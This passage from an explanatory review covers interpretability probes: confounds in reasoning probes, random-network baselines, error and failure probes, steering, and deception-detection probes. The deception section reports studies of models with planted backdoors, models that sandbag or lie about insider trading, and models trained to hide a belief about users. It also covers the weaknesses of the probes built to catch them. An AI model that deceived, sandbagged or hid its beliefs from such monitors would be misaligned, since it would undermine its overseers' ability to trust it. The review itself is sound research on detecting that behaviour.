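Here r is 0.6, so 64% of the true difference remains. Matching avoids this loss by keeping equal numbers of deductive and abductive questions in each format, but it would use only 8 of the 20 questions. *Confounds in neuroimaging* notes that studies also lose data when they match men and women on strength to stop a model from using either sex or strength to predict the other. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) warns that removing a confounder can itself leak information into the data.

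### Why the probe had to fall to chance

Sahoo and colleagues predicted what they could using the number of options, the length of the model's response and the dataset, then subtracted it. A new probe on what remained got about 33.5% of the labels right, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

This does not follow, because the dataset and the label are the same variable. The correlation between them is 1, so the share of any true difference that remains is 1 − 1² = 0. Once the dataset is among the predictors, the subtraction gives all three groups of questions the same average on every activation. A probe of this type finds its weights from differences between the group averages, so if there are none, its best solution is to set every weight to zero. Apart from small deviations due to the fitting procedure, the score would have fallen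 to chance even if the model had used a completely different method for each kind of reasoning.

Holding the dataset fixed would not have helped, because no LogiQA question is labelled "inductive". As with a barometer that never errs, the label and the dataset always vary together, so frequencies cannot show which one the probe detects. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have removed genuine signal. They suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length, but leave this to later work. That test would also be inconclusive, because LogiQA and ARC questions both have four options and a probe could still separate them by their wording.

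The experiment shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, because the labels would have been just as easy to predict if the model reasoned the same way throughout. The model may still reason differently about the three datasets.

### Steering and the written answers

Sahoo and colleagues also tried steering. They took the direction from the average activations for one kind of reasoning to those for another, and added it at layer 32 while the model answered at most 15 questions that it had previously got wrong. It now got 40.0% of them right. With random directions of the same strength, it got 31.7% right on average. Their p-value, the chance of a random direction doing at least as well, comes from counting such directions:

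p = (1 + random directions that did at least as well) / (1 + random directions tried)

Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so p = 6/21, or 0.286. The steering had no significant effect, but this test could hardly have found one. Even if the chosen direction had beaten all 20, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 40.0% score was six right answers out of 15, and the random directions averaged almost five. Steering could also change the kind of reasoning without producing more right answers. It did not change the apparent kind of reasoning noticeably more often than random directions did, though the sample was just as small.

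They then matched each of the model's written answers to the most similar of three short descriptions, one for each kind of reasoning. The matches agreed with the labels 42.5% of the time. Since guessing would give 33.3%, they concluded that the model uses largely the same strategy throughout. But with several hundred answers, a gap of nine percentage points is probably not due to chance. The answers may differ slightly in their reasoning, or they may only repeat words from the questions.

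A better experiment would break the link between format and label before training a probe. Sahoo and colleagues propose testing all three kinds of reasoning in one format, and comparing different types of question within LogiQA. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used this approach to study whether probes can detect that a model recognises it is being tested. Prompts from tests usually look like tests, so the researchers varied context and format separately, in a two-by-two design. Probes trained in the usual way mostly followed the format, and failed on prompts moved into the other format. In a balanced design of this kind, r is zero, so residualisation would remove none of the true difference. Some signals that predict wrong answers partly survive controls for format.

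### Probes on random networks

A probe can also produce convincing results on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

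*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over each review. Some activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon, but it helps less when a probe does far better than chance.

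Such a probe can work on a random network because the network still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting numbers, and traces of them survive the random layers. The probe can learn from its training labels that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews, so the network doesn't need to represent sentiment.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, these scores were about as high for randomised networks as for trained ones. They fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word new random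 numbers, which fits the explanation above. Features in trained networks did become less tied to individual words in later layers, while those in random networks stayed simple, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to compare a trained network with randomised copies of itself instead of with guessing. The p-value has the same form as in the steering experiment, with randomised networks in place of random directions. The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each:

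- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model.** The researchers kept the trained starting numbers for each word and randomised the layers above. A probe on the starting numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random ones.

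A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. The starting numbers already hold much of what a probe needs to identify parts of speech, and the test measures only what training adds to a random network's performance. What the test can show therefore depends on which parts of the network are randomised. In the place-name test, both networks had the same starting numbers, so the test isolated the contribution of the later layers.

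The same comparison would be a useful check on the reasoning probe. If a randomised Qwen3-14B also separated the three datasets perfectly, the 100% result would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. Even if the randomised model did worse, format could still be the explanation, because a trained model might be better than a random one at recognising the style of an examination question.

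### Information that a network does not use

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label, which a probe could predict only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3%, but on the arbitrary labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The more complex probe's success therefore depended more on its own capacity to memorise than the linear probe's did.

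A network may also contain information that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task, yet a probe predicted it from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word representations learned earlier from other text.

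Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing every direction from which a linear probe could read it. A probe on BERT's final activations identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Removing broad parts of speech, which a probe identified with 92% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

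## Internal warning signals for wrong answers and failed actions

Tense and parts of speech are properties of a text. Engineers who monitor AI systems usually want to predict something about the system itself, namely whether it is about to make a mistake. Even if a probe can do this, the trace it reads in the activations may only share a cause with the error, such as a difficult input:

trace in the activations ← difficulty of the input → error

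Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. The highest of these is a simple measure of the model's confidence, and an error is more likely when it is low. An error probe adds information only if it detects something that this measure does not.

### Errors that output confidence misses

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much activation probes add to output confidence. The probes predict the loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.7 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. A model makes a confident error when it gives, say, 95% to a wrong token and 1% to the right one. The loss is then high, but output confidence is also high, so it gives no warning of the error.

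To train a probe for such errors, Carmichael predicted each token's loss from the output confidence and the overall size of the activations, then subtracted this prediction from the actual loss. This is residualisation again, applied to the label instead of the activations. Carmichael labelled tokens 1 if their loss was higher than predicted and 0 otherwise, then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations at one layer. Unlike the dataset in the reasoning experiment, these controls do not determine the label, so the probe can still find a signal.

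Carmichael then ranked other tokens by probe score and by loss, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for confidence and activation size. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. The reduction was smallest in GPT-2, at 43.8%, and largest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 75.8%. Most of what the probes appeared to reveal about errors was therefore already visible in the output.

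Even the remaining correlation partly reflects the output. Confidence is only the highest probability, whereas entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over all tokens. Controlling for entropy as well lowered the correlation from 0.289 to 0.211 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer, which feeds directly into the output. Adding its predictions to the original two controls lowered GPT-2's correlation to 0.140.

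This remainder has little practical value so far. Carmichael flagged the 20% of tokens with the highest probe scores and the 20% with the lowest confidence, and counted any token with above-median loss as an error. In GPT-2, errors that only the probe flagged made up 14.9% of all errors. Replacing the probe's flags with random ones would have given 13.0%, because confidence misses about 65% of errors at this setting and random flags would catch a fifth of those. On three question-answering tests, the probe alone caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors in seven of nine combinations of model and test. Carmichael's abstract describes this as about one in eight, but the study has no random baseline for these tests. When models confidently stated falsehoods, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing.

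The signal can also nearly disappear while a model improves. Carmichael followed two Pythia models through training. Early on, both had a controlled correlation of about 0.3. By the end, it was 0.246 in the smaller model and 0.106 in the larger one. The larger model's correlation was near the level that Carmichael treats as no signal, although that model had become the better predictor of text. The larger model still makes errors, and they must have causes that this kind of probe can hardly detect.

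### When the control is noisy

If a probe still predicts errors after we control for confidence, it might have found a separate contributor to those errors. For example, a middle layer might contain evidence against the token the model favours, and later layers might fail to use that evidence. Even then, the contributor would be that failure, not the evidence itself.

The other possibility is that output confidence measures the common cause imperfectly. A second barometer with errors of its own left the first one still useful for predicting storms, and the same thing can happen here. Suppose that the probe score X, the loss Y and the control C all depend on the difficulty of the passage, Z, and are otherwise unrelated. Let a, b and c be their correlations with Z. In the simplest, linear case, X and Y correlate at ab, X and C at ac, and Y and C at bc. The correlation between X and Y after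 controlling for C is then

(ab − ac × bc) / √[(1 − a²c²)(1 − b²c²)] = ab(1 − c²) / √[(1 − a²c²)(1 − b²c²)]

This is a special case of a formula in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*. Here c² is the control's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects Z. The control screens off the probe only when c² is 1, which makes the numerator zero. At any lower value, some correlation remains, even though the probe is purely a symptom.

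Now let a be 0.8 and b be 0.64, so X and Y correlate at 0.512 before any control. The last column of the table gives the reliability at which this purely symptomatic probe would match the GPT-2 results to within 0.003.

| Control in GPT-2 | Correlation that remained | Reliability that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0% |
| Confidence and activation size | 0.289 | 62% |
| Confidence, activation size and entropy | 0.211 | 75% |
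| Confidence, activation size and final-layer prediction | 0.140 | 85% |

Nobody has measured these reliabilities, and other values of a and b would give different reliabilities. The example also simplifies how confidence relates to loss, which both come from the same output probabilities. But the example shows that a probe with no influence on errors could produce results like these if each control captured difficulty a little better than the one before.

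More data would not remove the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated studies that test whether one measure predicts an outcome beyond another. False positives were most common when samples were large and reliability was moderate, and in some cases their rate approached 100%. A large sample makes it almost certain that the leftover correlation is not zero, but does not show where it comes from. Similarly, Carmichael trained 20 probes on GPT-2 from different starting points, and their scores agreed almost perfectly. This agreement shows that the signal is stable, but not whether it is a cause or a symptom.

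Better controls help reduce bias. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* finds that an artefact explains earlier results suggesting that a more reliable control could sometimes leave more bias. As the control improves, the probe's correlation with the error should shrink towards zero if the probe is only a symptom, but level off above zero if it also reflects a separate contributor. Carmichael found some evidence of levelling off in Qwen 2.5 7B, where making the final-layer network up to eight times wider did not reduce the remaining correlation. However, a wider network that reads the same layer is not necessarily a better measure of difficulty.

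### Steering along an error probe

Steering is a more direct test. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) applies it to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The paper steers seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along each model's probe direction at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned a false answer into a correct one.

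The paper gives two possible reasons why steering failed. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or steering one layer at one position by a fixed amount may have been the wrong intervention. The models may also never have learned the facts in question, in which case steering along any direction could not have supplied them. Steering might then fail even if the direction influenced whether the model made something up or admitted ignorance.

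*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar result for medical questions. A probe could detect a type of failure, but targeted steering did not correct it, and cruder interventions lowered performance by 3.6 and 12.1 percentage points. These drops suggest that the direction overlaps with something the model needs. The direction might share activations with useful computation or be a necessary part of correct reasoning, but the data don't show which.

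Steering worked much better on an agent that browses the web. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a list of the actions available on each live web page, and counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list. About a third of 2,071 actions were hallucinated. A typical mistake was typing into a search box that did not exist. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, predicted these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering would correct about 28 of every 100 actions and spoil about 5.

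The steering effect is much better evidence of a causal role than the probe's AUROC, and the information the agent needed was in the prompt. But Aghzal and colleagues call it only a partial explanation. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. In Woodward's terms, the relation between the direction and the mistake is invariant only over a narrow range of changes. The direction may describe how this agent handles one prompt format rather than why web agents in general invent search boxes.

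They also looked for the parts of the model responsible. The best of many attempts to strengthen some components and weaken others corrected only 8.9% of the hallucinations. Corrupting the list of actions often changed a valid choice, which shows that the list matters. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history. The cause of a choice therefore differed between steps, and a single direction that shifts most of the choices did not necessarily produce each of them.

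### Conflicting evidence and commitment to an answer

A probe can also detect a cause of errors and still fail to predict them. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step, for example by adding 1 to the correct value or multiplying it by 10. In all five model set-ups, a probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Among the corrupted problems, however, the same probe was close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong answer.

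Goel and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the same problem, so there is good reason to think the planted values caused these failures. But the planted value was there whether or not the model recovered. As with syphilis and paresis, the planted value helps explain why the model failed on the altered version of a problem and not on the clean one, but not why it failed on that problem and recovered on another.

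*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies both the conflict and the model's response to it in vision-language models that answer questions about medical images. It describes two types of failure. In an arbitration failure, a model that answers correctly from the image alone changes its answer because of a misleading sentence in the prompt. For example, an X-ray shows pneumonia, but the model answers that there is none because the text says that the patient has no cough. In a brake failure, the model gives a definite answer even though part of the image that the diagnosis depends on is missing.

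Zhu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for the failures. Attention heads are components that carry information from one token to another. A head that is active during failures may only share a cause with them, so the researchers suppressed heads one at a time. They kept those whose suppression greatly reduced the model's preference for the wrong answer but only slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions. For arbitration failures, this left six of the 1,152 heads in Hulu-Med 4B.

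The table gives the results for this model on examples that Zhu and colleagues had not used to choose the heads. They chose a separate set of heads for brake failures and compared each set with an equal number of random heads.

| Behaviour | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Chosen heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a misleading sentence placed before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
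| Follows a misleading sentence placed just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| Answers "unknown" when the relevant part of the image is missing | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |

Removing the chosen heads prevented about two thirds of the arbitration failures when the sentence came before the question, but only 28% when the sentence came just before the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a sentence so close to the answer can influence it by a shorter route that bypasses these heads.

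They then trained two probes on the activations at each layer. Probe A predicted whether the prompt contained conflicting evidence, and its AUROC peaked above 0.97 at around layers 17 to 21. Probe B predicted whether the model would follow the misleading sentence. It was most accurate three to five layers later, with a macro F1 score (an average over the two outcomes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.85 to 0.87. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the order of the peaks suggests that the model represents the conflict before it determines its answer.

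When Zhu and colleagues removed the chosen heads, Probe A worked as well as before, but Probe B became much less accurate. Some loss is unsurprising, because Probe B had learned to predict the intact model's behaviour, which had changed. But if removing the heads had simply scrambled the activations, Probe A should have become less accurate too. Another method, which translates each layer's activations into a provisional answer, also suggests that the activations were not simply scrambled. The provisional answer switched from right to wrong between layers 18 and 25 in the intact model, but stayed right when the heads were removed.

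Suppose we ask why the model gave the wrong diagnosis. The misleading sentence explains it in part, since the model was right without it. The heads explain how the sentence came to change the answer, and removing them usually prevents the failure. The structure seems to be roughly

misleading sentence → chosen heads → commitment to the wrong answer → wrong answer

Probe A's signal indicates that the sentence is present. The signal remains when most of the failures disappear, so it is not enough to produce them. It might still be necessary for them, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this by removing it. Probe B predicts failure better, but it probably reads an early stage of the failure itself. Saying that the model answered wrongly because it had committed to the wrong answer explains very little. The heads explain more, even though neither probe reads them directly.

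The intervention has side effects, however. Zhu and colleagues argue that fixing a head's output breaks its link with whatever else influences the answer. That would justify the claim that the head has an effect, but setting its output to almost zero also removes any useful information it carried. Removing the arbitration heads lowered Hulu-Med 4B's accuracy on ordinary questions by 3.6 percentage points, and removing the brake heads lowered it by 9.3 points. The paper gives two figures for the drop from removing random heads in the brake test, 11.6 and 3.1 points, so it is unclear whether removing the chosen heads does less damage than removing random ones.

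The account of brake failures has other weaknesses. A probe could detect the damaged image from the early layers onwards, but removing the brake heads affected Probe B irregularly instead of weakening it. Removing random heads also made the model say "unknown" more often. The brake heads may therefore make the model more ready to give definite answers in general, rather than form part of a mechanism that judges whether the image shows enough. If so, they would still help explain why the model answered, but would not show that it had misjudged the evidence.

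### The steps before a robot fails

Predicting a robot's failure also requires deciding when the failure begins. The model OpenVLA turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran it on five simulated tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with normal images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the view.

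They trained a linear probe on runs with the rectangle to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed runs, the probe separated the last 15 steps before the recorded failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. For comparison, they measured how much the robot's chosen actions varied when they slightly altered the image. This measure had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

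The probe transferred only partly to other visual changes. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the probe's AUROC was 0.689 without retraining. This makes it less likely that the probe was only detecting the black rectangle, but it could still be responding to poor images in general. They also changed the colours, but this caused no failures in 100 runs, so the AUROC for that change is undefined.

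The software's timing of failures could also make prediction look easier than it is. The software records a failure when the arm picks up the wrong object, drops an object, or stops making progress. Otherwise, it records a failure if time runs out. It counts progress as stopped if the arm has barely moved closer to its target over 25 steps. The 15 steps before such a failure fall within the stall, so the probe may be detecting a failure that has already begun. When time runs out, the last 15 steps are the end of the run, so a signal that tracked elapsed time could identify them. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their probe may be detecting the robot's progress through the task.

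The probe would also make a poor alarm as it stands. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run in those same runs. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA often fails even with normal images. But a run has at most one recorded failure, so most of the warnings were probably false or repeated.

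Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on runs that shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so they describe the result as "retrospective separability" and not as prediction of failures in independent runs. They do not claim that the activations contain information unavailable from the camera images. They did not alter the activations the probe reads, and they say that its accuracy does not show that OpenVLA uses the feature to choose its actions or reveal a mechanism of failure. To test this, they propose changing a feature identified on some tasks and checking that actions and outcomes on other tasks change as predicted, and that random changes of the same size do not have the same effect.

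The experiment does identify one cause of failure, though not through the probe. Mahato and Ren put the rectangle over the image themselves, and the robot failed in 40 more runs out of 100 than it did from the same starting positions without the rectangle.

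## Probes that detect deception

Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and is trying to achieve, whereas a robot that drops an object has failed whatever happened inside its controller. A chatbot that gives a user the wrong date may have deceived the user or simply made a mistake. Researchers have nevertheless trained probes to detect deception in language models. The name "deception probe" suggests an explanation, so if such a probe fires and the model then misleads a user, people may conclude that the model did so because it was being deceptive.

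A probe's output can explain a misleading answer only if the probe detects deception itself, rather than something that often accompanies it, and the state it detects contributes to the answer.

### Training a deception probe

Early probes of this kind were built for models with planted backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues had trained models to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a warning sign of this misbehaviour in the models' activations. Their method needs almost no data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt it in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). In their version, the model is asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations at the answers "no" and "yes".

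*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, in which each example combines a short factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. Each statement appears with both instructions, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which one came before it. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true.

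Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on more realistic scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an inside tip, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Natarajan and colleagues put the AUROC on such scenarios above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

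Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this detection rate only by following the original paper's released code, which appears to differ from the method the paper describes. The described method averages the token scores within each response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. Detection fell to 73.2% under the described method, so the original threshold must have been more lenient and flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The correction does not affect the AUROC. At the corrected rates, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

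The training labels record only which instruction the model received. A probe could therefore learn to detect an intention to deceive, the topic of deception or the wording of the instruction, much as the reasoning probe could learn to recognise datasets. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They concluded that the probes capture deceptive intent, but we would expect the same result if the probes detected the wording of the instruction.

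### The problem of labels

To test a deception probe, researchers need responses that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they do not yet have them. (Chughtai had also worked on the 2025 probe.)

Misleading behaviour need not be strategic. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what they expect the opponent to conclude. To tell a learned habit from strategic deception, we have to change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues suspect that many models with backdoors are more like the dog. If so, we may learn little about strategic deception from a probe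 that detects them.

Role-play also makes it hard to label answers as deceptive. In one benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction.

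A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

Cooney and colleagues tried to create lies with better evidence that the model believed otherwise. For example, they trained models to treat every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The researchers also kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires some other way to detect the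 lie. The tests can therefore include only lies that are detectable in at least one way.

Even when researchers agree about what a model believes, they can label the same kind of response differently. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to answer as a medieval peasant and labelled its false statements honest, because they came from the character's limited knowledge. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a medieval physician and labelled that character's false statements lies, because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could mislead users just as badly. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a probe that scored perfectly on one test would do badly on the other.

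### Performance in 2026

The evaluation by Cooney and colleagues is probably the most careful so far. It tested detectors on lies that 31 models told when a prompt encouraged lying, and on lies told by 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something. On the prompted lies, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The table compares results on the two kinds of lie, using the same underlying models for both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5.

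| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe built by the 2025 method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The 2025 method still ranks trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary responses separates the two poorly. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but this result favours that detector because the researchers had used such reasoning to select the training examples.

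The probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted models to keep the secret about gender, without training them to, the 2025 method still scored near chance. It seems to miss this kind of lie whether models are prompted or trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training the models probably caused its decline.

Other tests also show that probes perform much better on some kinds of deception than on others. Natarajan and colleagues applied the 2025 instructions to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to deny facts it knows. When they picked the best of their deception-specific probes for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to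 0.797.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared six detectors on lies told by four models. None of the detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model when the threshold was set separately for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers. Current probes therefore often provide useful evidence of lying, but they cannot justify much confidence that a particular model is honest.

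### What the probes may be reading instead

A persona in the prompt can affect both the probe and the truth of the answer:

probe's score ← persona in the prompt → false answer

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes using 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the sun goes round the Earth. They first compared the false answers a model gave as these characters with the true answers it gave as an ordinary assistant. A probe could identify these false answers from the prompt alone, so they then placed both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

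They also tested whether probes flag disobedience as lying. For example, the model is told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. Its answer is either (13), which is correct but disobeys the instruction, or [11], which is wrong but obeys it. The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means a probe always scores the true answer as more honest.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
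|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 method | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 2025 method, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 2025 method, role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Several probes did worse than guessing once the persona was the same for both answers. A probe that depended only on the prompt would have scored 0.5, the same as guessing, so these probes must also have been responding to something correlated with true answers in this setting. One candidate is disobedience, since a model playing a flat-earther breaks character when it gives a true answer. Another is how unlikely the model was to write that answer by itself.

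Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe partly on questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, to separate truth from obedience. The probe did well on all their tests, but they had designed its training data with these confounders in mind, and they expect that there are others. The probe detects answers that contradict what the model would normally say, whatever the reason. It is therefore better described as a "falsehood probe" than a "deception probe", and it does not explain why the model gave the false answer.

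A probe can also score well by detecting the wording of an answer instead of deception. One dataset contains hazardous questions that models can answer, but they often claim not to know. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were such denials. Al Zami and colleagues point out that a rule that flags every denial of knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset without reading any activations. They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, using only responses that read "I do not know the answer." They had derived several directions from the model's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. At the model's middle layer, none of these directions separated the lies from the honest answers better than random directions.

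They had more success with a direction based on knowledge. To find it, they gave each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, and followed every question with the same denial of knowing the answer. The difference in activations distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, barely did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. A denial is a lie partly because the model knows the answer. But the model also knows the answers to many questions that it answers honestly, so its knowledge does not explain why it denied knowing this one.

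A probe may learn a signal that doesn't transfer to other scenarios, even when the activations contain one that would. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on other scenarios from the 2025 paper. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those scenarios scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using only the 100 main patterns of variation in the role-play activations, so the information was available. The role-play probe seems to have relied heavily on surface features of its training scenarios instead.

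In Gupta and colleagues' tests, two of the 2025 probes often fired on sarcasm, actors' lines and translations of deceptive sentences. These are false alarms for a probe meant to detect deception. However, a user who asks for a villain's lines may be more likely to get a misleading answer later, so a probe that fired on those lines could still have some predictive value.

### Does the direction contribute to deception?

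Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not publish a test of whether changing the activations along their probe's direction changes how often the model deceives. In a small test by Al Zami and colleagues, steering the model along one of their role-play directions made it less likely to disclose a hidden fact.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports the largest effects. Some prompts told Llama 3.1 70B to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. For each kind of prompt, Luikham calculated the average difference in activations between deceptive and honest cases, then steered the model along that direction. Another model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how much it concealed and how much it made up. The table shows the effect of steering along the *instructed* deception direction on prompts that didn't tell the model to deceive.

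| Type of deception | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the truth | 17.4 | 49.7 | 75.5 |
| Making something up | 1.3 | 6.2 | 84.8 |

Subtracting the direction made about 97% of responses honest in cases where the unsteered model had made something up. Random directions of the same strength did so 35% of the time on average, so part of the effect probably came from disturbing the model in any direction.

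These results show that some directions influence deception, but not that a probe relies on those directions. Luikham's probes worked best on the response tokens, where a probe for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of 0.981. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where such a probe had an AUROC of only 0.604.

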